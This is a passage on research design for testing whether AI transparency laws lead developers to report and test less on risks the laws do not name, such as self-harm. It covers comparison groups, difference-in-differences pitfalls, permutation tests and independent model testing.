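Two people should code each document without seeing the results for other years, and they should not combine the results into one safety score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and examined public evidence on ten models. They recommend reporting a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately, because a high score on one does little to predict the others. They also recommend fixing the model version and the number of attempts before testing starts.

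#### Finding a comparison group

The researchers would then compare developers covered by the laws with uncovered ones, on the unnamed risks only. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai might serve as the uncovered group, but the researchers would first need to check whether they meet the American thresholds. Mistral would be a poor choice of uncovered developer for studying the European rules, since it is based in the EU.

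A bigger problem is that a developer's score can't fall if it already reports nothing. Suppose detail on a harm the law doesn't name would have fallen by a quarter at every developer, even without the law. A covered developer's score would drop from 2 to 1.5, while an uncovered developer's score of 0 would stay at 0. Difference-in-differences would then wrongly attribute the fall of 0.5 to the law. Researchers should therefore leave out risks on which the uncovered group already scores close to zero.

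California requires a transparency report only for models above its computing threshold, so another option is to compare a large developer's models above the threshold with its smaller ones. Staying within one company would remove many of the differences between companies. But the same people may test both kinds of model, and if the law drew them away from self-harm testing, both kinds would get less of it. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the law had displaced testing.

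Statistics can still be useful with few companies. If the laws covered five of nine developers, for example, there would be 126 ways to choose which five. Researchers could calculate the apparent effect for each grouping and see where the real one ranks. If the real grouping showed the largest fall, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The fall could still reflect some other difference between the groups, such as the lawsuits that American developers face.

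#### Checking the documents against the models

Reports can get longer while testing gets worse, so the study also needs results that don't come from developers. Outside researchers could run the same private set of tests on each new model, covering self-harm, bias, fraud and medical advice as well as the named risks. They would have to start before developers withdraw older versions, since nobody could test those afterward. These tests would serve the same purpose as inspectors' citations in the nursing home studies.

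They would also help distinguish between the possible explanations. If a covered developer reports less about self-harm, neglect becomes more plausible if its new models handle suicidal users worse and less plausible if they handle them better. Only figures for staff time could show whether the people who left self-harm testing moved to the risks that the law names.
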